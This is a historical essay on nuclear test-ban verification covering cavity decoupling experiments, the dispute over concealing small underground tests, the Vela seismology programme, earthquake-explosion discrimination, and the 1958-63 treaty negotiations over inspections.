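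Shortly before the Sterling test, a computer calculation predicted a decoupling factor of about 125. The measured factor was 72, plus or minus 8, about a quarter of what Latter had first claimed. The 380-ton explosion therefore produced a seismic signal like that of an explosion of just over 5 tons. Later analysts found that a larger cavity would not have raised the factor. Although the pressure was 1.8 times the limit set by Latter's rule, the explosion was still almost fully decoupled.

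The factor of 70 applies only to low frequencies. A tamped explosion shatters rock over a wide region, so it behaves like a large source of waves, rich in low frequencies. A decoupled explosion behaves like a small source, which keeps more of its strength at high frequencies. In a calculation for 10 kilotons that the National Research Council reproduces, the tamped explosion's waves begin to weaken above 2 cycles per second, while the decoupled explosion's waves begin to weaken only above 12.5. The factor therefore falls from 70 to about 15 at 10 cycles per second. Sykes puts the high-frequency factor for Sterling at less than 20. High frequencies fade with distance, so the smaller factor helps only monitors with instruments fairly close by. By 2000 monitors had far more such instruments, because data had become available from stations in Russia, Central Asia, China and Mongolia.

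The Soviet Union carried out the only larger experiment. In 1971 it exploded a 64-kiloton device about a kilometre down in a salt dome at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, which left a cavity some 74 metres across. In 1976 it exploded a device of 8 to 10 kilotons in that cavity. A cavity made by a tamped explosion in salt can fully decouple only about 5 per cent of that explosion's yield. The limit at Azgir was therefore a little over 3 kilotons, and the 1976 explosion was about three times too large to be fully decoupled.

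The explosion in the cavity had a magnitude of 4.06, compared with 6.06 for the first explosion, so its signal was a hundredth as strong. If the signal is proportional to yield, the smaller yield accounts for a factor of six to eight and the cavity for the remaining factor of 12 to 15. Stations across Europe and Asia recorded the explosion, as did some as far away as Canada. News reports at the time said that analysts had promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

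The Azgir explosion casts doubt on the idea that an undersized cavity loses its effect only gradually. Computer models adjusted to fit Sterling give a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, four or five times the 12 to 15 estimated from distant stations' recordings. The National Research Council also gives 12 to 15, but it takes that figure from Sykes's own analysis, so it is not independent confirmation. Other researchers' measurements close to the explosion are much less certain, but they also fall well below the models. Anyone planning a hidden test from those models would have expected a signal several times weaker than the one the monitors received.

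| Claim or measurement | Decoupling factor | Magnitude lost |
|---|---|---|
| Latter's theory, 1959 | up to 300 | 2.5 |
| Teller and Latter, with heat-absorbing material, 1960 | up to 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Cowboy, first analysis | 100 to 150 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Cowboy, corrected | about 70 | 1.8 |
| Sterling, 0.38 kt, 1966, low frequencies | about 70 | 1.8 |
| Sterling, high frequencies | under 20 | under 1.3 |
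| Azgir, 8 to 10 kt, 1976, partly decoupled | 12 to 15 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

The remaining evidence is slight. In 1985 the United States fired Mill Yard, a test of about 20 tons, in a hemispherical cavity 11 metres in radius in soft Nevada rock. The Office of Technology Assessment interpreted the result as another decoupling factor of 70. The National Research Council calls the amount of decoupling uncertain, and the comparison was poor because the tamped explosion used for it was a hundred times larger and in a different place. The Soviet Union also fired six small devices in another Azgir cavity. Some Americans suspected that these were decoupling tests, but the cavity was full of water, which transmits the shock, and stations outside the country detected all six.

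### Seventy kilotons in a hole

In October 1999, during the Senate debate on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, Majority Leader Trent Lott quoted a speech by Lawrence Turnbull, chief scientist of the intelligence community's Arms Control Intelligence Staff. Turnbull had called decoupling credible for many countries and, according to Lott, had said it could weaken a signal by a factor of up to 70. Lott concluded that a tester could make a 70-kiloton explosion look like a 1-kiloton one, which the treaty's monitoring system would miss.

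The division is correct, but the cavity is the difficulty. Scaling up from Sterling, the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that fully decoupling 5 kilotons in salt at a depth of 820 metres requires a sphere at least 43 metres in radius, which could hold the Statue of Liberty with its pedestal. For 70 kilotons at the same depth, the yield is 14 times as large and the radius must grow by the cube root of 14, or about 2.4:

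43 m × (70/5)^(1/3) ≈ 104 m

The cavity would be 208 metres across, with a volume of about 4.7 million cubic metres. Making it would mean removing roughly ten million tonnes of salt without attracting attention. The usual method is to dissolve the salt, which takes about seven times the cavity's volume in fresh water, or over 30 million cubic metres here. The largest cavities of this kind in the Soviet literature hold about one million cubic metres. They are long and irregular, and are filled with brine that helps support their walls. A decoupled test would require removing the brine, and nobody knows whether such a cavity would then stand.

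Lott's other claim, that the monitoring system would miss a 1-kiloton signal, was also wrong for the countries that worried the Senate most. The network's designers aimed to detect magnitude 4 events everywhere. Sykes equates this magnitude with 0.2 to 0.5 kilotons in hard rock where seismic waves travel well, as they do in North Korea and much of Russia. Where waves travel poorly, magnitude 4 can correspond to anything from 0.8 to a few kilotons, so Lott might have been right about some of those regions if the network had only met its design standard. In practice, it already detected events well below magnitude 4 across most of the northern hemisphere, including China.

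Turnbull himself probably did not believe that a 70-kiloton test could be hidden. The National Research Council cites a 2002 paper of his for the general view among experts that decoupling is impractical above 10 kilotons.

### The range still in dispute

The serious argument is about tests of 1 to 10 kilotons. Turnbull gave two reasons for concern about hidden tests in this range. Mining and petroleum engineers already knew how to build large cavities in salt and hard rock, at a small cost compared with that of the nuclear material for a bomb. The technical literature also suggested that a tester could keep the radioactive debris underground. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Sykes cites against Turnbull, had conceded much of this in 1988. It saw cost and secrecy as considerable obstacles to making salt cavities for tests of up to 10 kilotons, but saw no other engineering obstacle.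 It also reported that experts agreed existing technology could probably produce a hard-rock cavity for a test of 1 or 2 kilotons.

*The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2011) makes the fullest case that decoupling is feasible. The institute opposed ratification, and its reviewers included former directors of weapons laboratories and of the CIA. The report cites William Leith, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, who concluded that a country could decouple tests of up to about 10 kilotons in salt domes with very little risk of detection. It also quotes the CIA's judgement that the technology to excavate hard-rock cavities for tests of several kilotons is on sale worldwide. It gives two good examples of what monitors have missed. India moved large amounts of earth before its 1998 tests without alerting American intelligence, which was watching the site.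 When North Korea tested in May 2009, after warning that it would, the international network detected no radioactive material.

The North Korean example is weaker than it looks, because that test was tamped. A tamped explosion melts the rock around it, which helps to seal in the gas. A decoupled explosion leaves the rock solid, with any cracks still in it, so the National Research Council considers leaks far more likely. The CIA's confidence about containment in hard rock also rested on data from past nuclear tests, and there is no public record of a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock. In 1993 American scientists exploded a kiloton of chemical explosive under Nevada, with two tracer gases added, and for months afterwards they detected both gases at the surface along faults. J. E. Carothers, who had headed the American panel that reviewed tests for leaks, said that he would not enter a hard-rock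 cavity built for 20 kilotons, even in a hard hat, and that building one would be an unprecedented feat of engineering.

Depth explains much of the disagreement between Leith and Sykes. In 1993 Leith circulated a chart called the "Liberty Scale", which rated large underground spaces around the world in multiples of the volume of the Statue of Liberty cavity. It seemed to show room for tests of up to 15 kilotons in hard rock. Sykes objected that the chart ignored depth, and he is right about the physics, because a shallow cavity has to be larger than a deep one to muffle the same explosion. Of the ten large hard-rock cavities on which Leith had published data, five were far too shallow, among them a Norwegian skating rink 25 to 50 metres down. The three that Sykes could assess as possible sites could muffle tests of about 1.5 kilotons at most. But he was assessing existing cavities, and Leith's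 larger point was about what a determined country could build.

Turnbull also listed two Soviet explosions as known cases of evasive testing in mines, though neither was decoupled. One, of about 2 kilotons, broke up ore on the Kola Peninsula in 1972, and 47 stations with open records detected it. The other, of 0.3 kilotons, was meant to suppress methane in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979. An array in Norway recorded it at magnitude 3.3, but seismologists published their analysis of that recording only in 1993, a year after *The New York Times* had reported the explosion. The second example therefore gives Turnbull some support, but it shows a failure to recognise a small explosion rather than success in muffling one.

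Geography further limits the use of salt cavities. North Korea has no known salt deposits, and much of Iran and western China is too dry for dissolving salt on this scale. Soviet explosions left some cavities in salt that could fully decouple a kiloton or more, but these are all in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, so Russia lost them when the Soviet Union broke up. Earthquakes and large chemical explosions are rare in most salt regions, so any tremor there is suspicious. Sykes used signals from explosions in the water-filled cavity at Azgir and from other explosions to estimate that monitors could detect events of about magnitude 3 in Russia's thick salt deposits. That magnitude corresponds to a fully decoupled test of about 3 kilotons if the decoupling factor is 70, or less than 1 kiloton if high-frequency recordings reduce the factor to 20.

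Two days before Lott's speech, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America, which together represented about 4,000 seismologists, had given a similar answer in a statement they had spent a year drafting. The American Institute of Physics reprinted it in *American Geophysical Union Statement on Monitoring the Test Ban Treaty* (1999). The societies accepted that decoupling works, but considered it credible only for countries with long practical experience of testing, and only for "yields of at most a few kilotons". They added that no country could count on hiding a whole programme of tests. The Seismological Society of America's *SSA and AGU Update Position Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records that both societies reaffirmed the statement four times between 2003 and 2017 before revising it.

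A few kilotons and 10 kilotons are not very far apart, but more seismology alone will not resolve the difference. The Office of Technology Assessment traced it to how people reason about a chain of uncertain steps. Some see that monitoring can fail at any step and conclude that a country could cheat. Others see that cheating can also fail at any step, since the country must dig the cavity in secret, dispose of the excavated material, keep the roof from collapsing, contain the gas, and trust a prediction of the signal based on very few explosions. Under cautious assumptions about monitoring and generous ones about evasion, a test of 10 or even 20 kilotons could escape detection by a network with stations inside the Soviet Union. With the assumptions reversed, the same network would detect a test of a fraction of a kiloton. Most experts the office consulted put the limit at about 5 kilotons,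 provided that the treaty also set strict rules for large industrial explosions, which could otherwise hide a muffled test.

### Motive and validity

Killian, Eisenhower's former science adviser, came to regard the idea as political. In his memoirs, which Sykes quotes, he wrote that Teller wanted "a dramatic demonstration of the possibilities of cheating" and called the big hole "a bizarre concept, contrived as part of a campaign to oppose any test ban". He regretted that supporters of a ban had not made it clearer when a question that seemed technical was not really technical.

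The decoupling question was at least partly technical, though Killian may well have been right about Teller's motive. Bethe had the opposite motive and still presented the theory to the Soviets as sound. The Soviets had every reason to find a flaw in it but could not. The Cowboy and Sterling tests then confirmed that a large cavity muffles an explosion, and the seismologists who defended the 1996 treaty have never denied it.

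Teller and Latter's errors were in their numbers and in how confidently they presented them. The measured factor was about a quarter of their figure of 300. No experiment supported the factor of 2,000, and a later one contradicted it. Sykes complains that within a year of working out the theory they were presenting it as well developed and well tested. They also treated digging the cavity as a minor detail. By the later Sterling scaling, their 300-kiloton test would have needed a cavity about 170 metres in radius, with some twenty times the volume of the largest dissolved-salt cavities in the Soviet literature. Killian's statement that the technique had proved much more difficult than its advocates expected is better supported.

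Governments have done little to test the decoupling argument, despite its great influence. There is no public record of a decoupled nuclear explosion in a mined cavity in salt or hard rock, the two settings that Turnbull had in mind. The United States continued testing underground until 1992, but after Sterling it exploded nuclear devices in cavities only at very small yields. According to the National Research Council, larger experiments never seemed important enough to receive priority or money.

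## The seismology programme of 1959 to 1971

Lloyd Berkner's panel first met on 6 January 1959, a week after officials in Washington had heard the Hardtack results. Killian had asked it to find ways to improve the Geneva network without adding staffed posts. Its twelve members included Hans Bethe, the seismologists Frank Press and Jack Oliver, and Carl Romney, who gave Congress his discouraging estimates within weeks.

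The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) reviewed thirteen techniques and judged four promising with existing technology. Replacing the ten seismometers at each post with about 100 would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. The factor would be 3.2 if the noise at each instrument were fully independent, but neighbouring instruments pick up some of the same noise. Putting instruments several thousand feet down boreholes might bring a tenfold gain, if engineers could make them work at that depth.

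The panel also proposed a grid of unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart, about 35 for every staffed post. At that spacing, an average of nine stations would record a clear first motion from a 1-kiloton test in ground like Nevada's. Equipment would cost $10,000 to $30,000 per station. About 1,200 stations would cover the fifth of the world's land where earthquakes are frequent. By March the panel thought such a grid could identify 98 per cent of 1-kiloton events, but nobody built it.

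Surface waves offered a way to identify earthquakes without first motion. The two kinds are Love waves, which shake the ground sideways, and Rayleigh waves, which roll it like an ocean swell. Early work at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory suggested that the ratio between the two, measured at a single station, could identify about a tenth of earthquakes equivalent to 5 to 23 kilotons. The panel estimated that a network using surface waves could identify at least 25 per cent, and perhaps many more, since the existing instruments were not designed for the purpose. More than four years before the 1963 treaty, the government therefore had a strong hint of the method that eventually worked, though most of the debate stayed on first motion.

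The panel complained that seismology had received less support than other sciences, and said that research was certain to bring "many improvements that cannot now be predicted". In March it proposed a budget, which Richards and Zavales give as about $18 million a year for seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years for chemical and nuclear explosions to provide data. Pure seismology in the United States had until then received about $0.7 million a year, so the panel was asking for about 25 times as much, and Congress provided it. The earlier figure evidently leaves out some military work, because the Defense Department had already paid for Lamont's long-period seismographs in the early 1950s (*Maurice Ewing, Frank Press, and the long-period seismographs at Lamont and Caltech*, 2014).

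### Project Vela and the standard stations

The Defense Department started the programme, Project Vela, on 2 September 1959 under its Advanced Research Projects Agency. The goals were to detect smaller explosions, find reliable ways of identifying them and develop techniques for on-site inspection. *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961), named after the project's underground branch, put its first year's spending at $10 million. After Eisenhower announced an expansion in May 1960, the rate rose to about $66 million a year. Much of this evidently went to work other than seismology. *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (National Research Council, 1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or about $20 million a year, close to what the panel had asked for.

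Vela's planners wanted to set off small nuclear explosions. The Soviets objected that the Americans could use these to develop weapons. They had some reason to worry, since the Defense Department planned to add equipment for studying weapons effects. The two sides never agreed on safeguards, so the United States went ahead with chemical explosions and postponed the nuclear ones indefinitely. After both countries resumed testing in September 1961, seismologists got most of their nuclear data from weapons tests instead.

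Seismologists also needed better instruments. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca were calibrated well enough to measure a magnitude. According to Barth, the Soviet scientists at Geneva in 1959 dismissed the Hardtack recordings because the American seismographs differed from the type the experts had recommended the year before. The Americans answered that no existing instrument, including the Soviet ones, met that specification. Identical, calibrated instruments around the world would at least prevent such arguments.

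The US Coast and Geodetic Survey built the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network with money from Vela. The network originally had 123 stations, according to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*. Each station had six seismometers, three for short-period waves and three for long-period waves. They avoided the band in between, where the Earth's constant background tremor is strongest. According to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*, the designers shaped the instruments' response to pick up surface waves from very small events. Every record began and ended with a calibration pulse, so seismologists could compare the size of a wave at any two stations. A centre in Washington copied the records onto microfilm for anyone who wanted them.

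The network had no stations in the Soviet Union, the country it was mainly meant to monitor. Lund Jacobsen (2020), in *Seismograph diplomacy*, records that Eastern Bloc organisations turned down invitations to join and that China and France also stayed out. She adds that the Americans presented the network to host countries as an advance in basic seismology and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. Its general aim was public, however, because Bates had described it in a journal for petroleum geologists.

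Military money changed seismology quickly. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes the science before Vela as "relatively primitive" and dependent on a handful of dedicated people with few resources. During the 1960s, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located and the precision of those locations both rose three- to fivefold. The resulting maps showed narrow belts of earthquakes outlining the plates of the Earth's crust, which helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. In 1969 the National Academy of Sciences said Vela had "spurred and underwritten" much of the field's growth. Some of the money paid for training. AIP's *Charles Archambeau* describes how the contractor that ran Vela's data centre lent Archambeau, a seismologist, the money for his studies in return for a promise to work there.

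Vela's funding left seismology dependent on a sponsor with its own priorities. Around 1967, when the network was essentially complete, Vela began to withdraw its support, and no civilian agency fully replaced it. By the mid-1970s, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a visit for maintenance or calibration.

### Early results

Several early findings made monitoring look easier. Boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five or ten, about what Berkner's panel had hoped for. Filtering the combined recordings from an array helped considerably, and instruments on the ocean floor gave useful data. At Fort Sill in Oklahoma, the first of seven arrays built to the Geneva experts' design seemed able to detect events of magnitude 4 from over 2,000 miles away. Identification was harder, and seemed reliable there only for events equivalent to about 5 kilotons or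 more.

The newer data also showed that there were fewer earthquakes to confuse with explosions. The count of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell by more than half, and the estimate for those above magnitude 4 fell even further, from 600 a year to 170.

On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear explosion, of about magnitude 4.8. Six stations of the new standard network and one in Sweden detected it, and analysts apparently recognised it as a nuclear test, but it did not appear widely in lists of Soviet tests until the 1980s. When the Atomic Energy Commission announced a Soviet underground test on 2 February 1962, the day it took place, most people thought it was the first. That explosion was much larger, at an estimated 40 to 50 kilotons, so detecting it was a weaker demonstration of the network's ability.

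On 10 December 1961, the United States set off Gnome, a 3-kiloton nuclear explosion in New Mexico salt. Based on the chemical explosions of Project Cowboy, scientists had expected a tamped shot in salt to produce a signal about two and a half times weaker than one in tuff. Instead, Gnome's signal was clearly stronger than that of the 5-kiloton Logan test in tuff, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it. This was the first clear sign to the Americans that explosions of equal yield could have quite different magnitudes in different regions.

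Analysts placed the explosion about 130 kilometres underground, when its real depth was about 350 metres. They had located it by comparing the arrival times of its waves with the times expected for average rock. Waves travel through the crust faster in some regions than in others, and these differences caused errors in both the estimated depth and the estimated position.

That mistake could have prevented an inspection under a treaty. In February 1960 the Soviets had proposed that inspectors could visit the site of an event only if stations had placed it within an area of 200 square kilometres, and not at all if it was more than 60 kilometres deep. Gnome lay outside the area that the calculations pointed to, and its apparent depth would have ruled out a visit anyway, so a nuclear test would have counted as an earthquake.

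Seismologists could correct for the effects of the crust, but they needed events in a region whose exact positions they already knew to work out the corrections for it. Richards and Zavales ask how much anyone could have trusted corrections in places without such events. This was a better argument for doubt than Romney's earthquake counts, and it applied most strongly to the Soviet Union, where the Americans had no stations or explosions of their own.

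Loose soil also made tests harder to detect. A test in alluvium, the loosely packed gravel and sand that fills desert valleys, gave a signal one-seventh as strong as a test of the same yield in tuff and one-fourteenth as strong as one in granite. By the later Nevada formula, an explosion in alluvium could have roughly ten times the yield of one in tuff and produce the same magnitude. But the ground above would probably collapse and leave a crater that satellites or aircraft could see.

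The cavity experiments made slow progress. In 1962 Vela's planners allowed a year and $3.2 million to prepare a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig it.

### Comparing surface waves with P-waves

None of this replaced first motion as a way of telling explosions from earthquakes. Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who specialised in quarry blasts, suggested looking for a "lonesome P", a strong P-wave with no S-wave after it. Many explosions turned out to produce S-waves also, so the test was unreliable.

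The method that worked compares two magnitudes for the same event. The first is mb, which seismologists measure from P-waves with a period of about a second. The second, Ms, comes from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds:

Ms = log₁₀(A/T) + 1.66 log₁₀ D + 3.3

A and T are amplitude and period, as in the formula for mb. Here A is in thousandths of a millimetre, and D is the distance from the source in degrees around the Earth. An analyst plots Ms against mb for many known earthquakes and explosions. The two kinds of event fall along separate lines, because an explosion has a much lower Ms than an earthquake with the same mb. A new event near the explosion line is suspicious.

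The main reason is the size of the source. An earthquake breaks rock along a fault that is large compared with the cavity left by an explosion, and the slip takes longer. The National Research Council explains that a large, slow source is better at generating long-period waves, while an explosion is a short, sharp push that puts more of its energy into short-period waves. *Physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods for earthquake/explosion discrimination* attributes about 0.35 units of the gap, on average, to a second cause, the difference between an explosion's outward push and an earthquake's slip along a fault.

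This comparison avoids the two main weaknesses of first motion. It uses the strength of whole groups of waves, so it still works when noise hides the first small movement. Rewiring a seismometer would not help a cheat either, because that doesn't change the size of the reading.

Brune, Espinosa and Oliver published the first large comparison of earthquakes and explosions in June 1963, six weeks before the Moscow talks that produced the limited treaty. Oliver was the Lamont seismologist who had sat on Berkner's panel. The three studied more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions, and matched events by the size of their short-period regional waves. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion of matching size.

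Liebermann and Pomeroy then applied the idea to standard magnitudes from distant stations, comparing surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with body-wave magnitude (mb). Longshot, an American nuclear test under the Aleutian Islands, had an Ms of only 3.9. An earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1, with surface waves about 160 times stronger. In 1967 they used the method to identify two events in southern Algeria as nuclear explosions.

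By 1971 the question was how small an event the method could identify. That year Lambert and Alexander compared explosions at the Nevada Test Site with earthquakes in Nevada. Their study, *Relationship of Body and Surface Wave Magnitudes for Small Earthquakes and Explosions*, was done at Teledyne Geotech under a Vela contract. Richards and Zavales report that the method seemed reliable to below mb 4, about the size of a 1-kiloton test in Nevada tuff. On average, the earthquakes' surface waves were more than six times as strong as those of explosions with the same mb. The two groups showed no sign of overlapping at the smallest sizes, although the later theoretical analysis predicted some overlap there. The results were not released for several years.

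Nevada was a favourable case because the Americans had many stations on the same continent. Monitoring Central Asia from abroad was harder. Israelsson (1971), using data from the Hagfors observatory in Sweden, wrote that the comparison appeared to separate explosions from earthquakes better than any other method. But small events often produced surface waves too weak to detect, which severely limited the comparison's use for positive identification. Some tests based on P-waves alone also worked well for Central Asian events. Israelsson correctly identified about 90 per cent of explosions and mistook a few per cent of earthquakes for explosions. Most of these earthquakes were deep, and a good depth estimate would have ruled them out.

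### How far monitoring had come

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963. Their evidence is strongest for the limit of magnitude 4.75 that the Americans had proposed in 1960. Records from the standard network were good enough to apply the new method routinely, worldwide, down to mb 4.5. They cite work by Sykes and others in which depth or location ruled out most events above that size as explosions, and comparing Ms with mb settled the remaining tenth or so. They add that the network would have needed more stations to improve detection in Europe and Asia. By the later formulas, a tamped explosion of mb 4.5 has a yield of about 5 kilotons in Nevada tuff and just over 1 kiloton at the main Soviet test site.

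Elsewhere they say that the United States wanted a capability of mb 4, which is a stricter standard. The evidence that anyone could have met it worldwide by the late 1960s is weaker. The Nevada study supports the claim that it could be met in Nevada, but the Swedish results suggest that outsiders could not yet do as well in Central Asia.

A later estimate is that the Geneva network of about 170 posts would have monitored the world down to mb 3. Signals at that magnitude are a tenth as large as at mb 4, and the tests that produce them have yields about 17 to 20 times smaller. The estimate rests on comparison with other networks, including 1990s designs with better instruments, so the Geneva posts might not have performed that well in their first years. But some of them would have been inside the Soviet Union, close enough to record regional waves, which would have given them a lasting advantage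 over the standard network.

Experts no longer needed access to the Air Force's secret data to assess seismic monitoring. In SIPRI's *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions* (1969), seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers, assessed the state of the art. Basham and Whitham's *Seismological Detection and Identification of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1971), a study for the Canadian government, used information that countries had sent to the United Nations about their seismic stations.

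Richards and Zavales say that the greatest improvements came from monitoring the underground weapons tests that the 1963 treaty still allowed, rather than from the earlier negotiations. The Geneva experts had only one underground nuclear explosion to study, Rainier, but by the end of the 1960s seismologists had hundreds. A complete ban in 1963 would have ended these tests, leaving seismologists to rely on earlier tests, chemical explosions and any stations the treaty placed on Soviet soil.

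## How the 1963 treaty came to leave out underground tests

The 1963 treaty let underground testing continue, although Eisenhower and Kennedy had both set out to stop it. The idea of an exemption predated the seismic data that later supported it. On 30 September 1958, before the October explosions in Nevada that led to more pessimistic estimates, Teller told American officials that a treaty should allow underground tests that were either undetectable by the monitoring system or below a fixed size. According to Burr and Montford's summary of the meeting record, he also said that Livermore was especially interested in developing small weapons.

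John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made a similar proposal in January 1959, and by then he could cite the new data. He wanted to ban tests in the air and allow underground ones until someone had solved the verification problem. Dulles answered that even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept a complete ban on American terms, the United States had to keep offering it or take the blame for ending the talks. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, argued in March that if a treaty allowed any testing, countries that wanted a bomb could use the loophole to develop one.

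### From "policeable" tests to a threshold

The talks had meanwhile stalled on the Soviet demand for a veto over inspections. On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban only "policeable" tests, meaning those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev refused, saying all tests were policeable. A month later, however, he made a concession on the veto. He wrote that if the three powers fixed the number of inspections in advance, they would not need to vote on each one, and that "no large number would be necessary". Negotiators argued about that number for the next four years.

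American officials at first thought that the number of inspection visits would have to be very large. In June 1959 they discussed 100 a year, and McCone thought even that too few. On 23 July George Kistiakowsky, who had replaced Killian as science adviser, told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 seismic events a year equivalent to at least half a kiloton. Unless inspectors visited all of them, he said, they would have a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below 5 kilotons. He added that a 100-kiloton explosion in a large cavity might look like one of half a kiloton. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

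In this case, wrong seismic estimates influenced a president. They relied on an inflated count of small earthquakes and a decoupling factor of 200, almost three times the factor that the Sterling test later measured. The Air Force kept its earthquake work so secret that a review found the error in the count only several years later.

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a compromise treaty that would ban tests in the air and under water, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which the Americans took to be 19 or 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit a fixed share of the unidentified events above that size, which the Americans expected to mean about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford put the share at 20 per cent, and Richards and Zavales at 30.

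The Soviets accepted the threshold on 19 March, along with a joint research programme to lower it. In return they wanted all three powers to promise not to test below the threshold during the research. The three had not tested since late 1958, so this would have prolonged an existing moratorium. McCone and the Defense Department objected to any promise that nobody could police, but Eisenhower overruled them and accepted a one-year moratorium. He no longer insisted on certainty. Kistiakowsky had assured him that, with a reasonable number of inspections, a cheat "would face a real risk of getting caught".

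The leaders still had to settle the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

The negotiators in Geneva continued, and their remaining disputes suggest that they were close to an agreement. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, record that on 26 July the Soviets at last named a number of inspections, three a year. The next day the two sides agreed on a precise definition of magnitude 4.75. The Americans wanted 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union in the first phase, and the Soviets offered 15. The Americans wanted inspections to begin after two years, and the Soviets after four. The two sides could probably have compromised on most of these points, but the American figure of 20 inspections was far from the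 Soviet offer of three.

Neither side knew how unequal the threshold would have been. Explosions of the same size send stronger seismic signals from Kazakhstan than from Nevada, so the Soviets had accepted a much tighter limit on their own tests than on American ones.

### The Soviet return to testing

Kennedy took office in January 1961 and sent a new negotiator, Arthur Dean, to Geneva with a softer position. In April Dean presented the first complete treaty text the United States had offered. It cut the posts in the Soviet Union to 19, and by the end of May the Americans had said they might accept as few as 12 inspections.

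The Soviets had lost interest. On the day Dean first outlined his position, Tsarapkin demanded that the monitoring organisation have a collective leadership, drawn equally from three groups of states, instead of a single administrator. He also accused France, which had begun testing in 1960, of testing on NATO's behalf. Jacobson and Stein call the accusation false, but they could not tell whether it was a pretext or a genuine worry. They think Soviet leaders may have decided the year before to resume testing as soon as they were ready.

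On 28 August Dean offered to drop the threshold altogether in return for more posts or more inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first device on 1 September. Others followed within days, and on 30 October it set off the largest nuclear explosion ever, of at least 50 megatons (50,000 kilotons). Such a series would have taken more than a few weeks to organise, and an American panel under Hans Bethe later concluded that much of the preliminary research had taken place during the moratorium. The American laboratories, by contrast, had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like a plan to resume testing. Kennedy wanted his first test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, which yielded 100 kilotons or more, but the laboratories could manage only 2.6 kilotons by 15 September.

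The episode showed only that a country could prepare to test without the other side noticing, since American acoustic sensors picked up the first Soviet explosion almost at once. There is no evidence that the Soviets had tested secretly during the moratorium, though American intelligence could not rule it out. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, had told Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck".

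On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban tests in the atmosphere without inspections, and Khrushchev refused. On 28 November the Soviets proposed a treaty covering the air, space and water, with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests. They also withdrew their offer of inspections, saying each country's own instruments would be enough. The Geneva conference broke up in January 1962.

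### Two drafts and an argument over numbers

Talks resumed in March 1962 in a committee of eighteen nations, though France never took its seat. By that summer, research under the Vela programme had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer earthquakes than the Americans had assumed. Dean told reporters in July that international control stations might become unnecessary. The administration quickly disowned the remark, but The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that scientists and officials were coming to agree with him.

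Kennedy's advisers now wanted a ban more than they feared cheating. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the president that a complete ban would probably favour the United States, which led in small, efficient weapons. He also saw an advantage in a ban limited to the atmosphere, because the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

On 27 August 1962 the Americans and the British proposed two treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and a limited one that left out underground tests. James Goodby, an American official who worked on the talks, says that offering both was his idea. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), he recalls drafting the limited treaty with a colleague, Thomas Pickering, and working through five versions with the British before the Defense Department saw it.

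The comprehensive draft set no threshold and left the number of inspections blank. An international commission of four Western, four Eastern and seven non-aligned members would oversee the monitoring. A panel led by Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defence, estimated that the system could detect tests down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff, but only down to 10 to 20 kilotons in loose soil. The panel thought the Soviets could still study most of the important principles of weapon design with tests small enough to escape detection.

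The limited draft needed no inspectors, and its bans were nearly the same as those in the 1963 treaty. It covered any explosion that sent radioactive debris across a border. *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (Bechhoefer, 1973) explains that without this clause, a country could have covered a bomb on the surface with a little earth and called the test underground.

The Soviets rejected the comprehensive draft because it required inspections and the limited one because it allowed underground tests. The dispute over inspections had by then lasted three years and would continue for almost another year.

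| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted in the Soviet Union | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No figure |
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 to 20, figure left open | None |
| November and December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| By March 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
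| July 1963 | Figure left open | None |

Dean (1963) explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the Americans calculated one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had claimed there were no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which gave 12 inspections. The Americans thought there were more, and set a maximum of 20 inspections, for 100 events.

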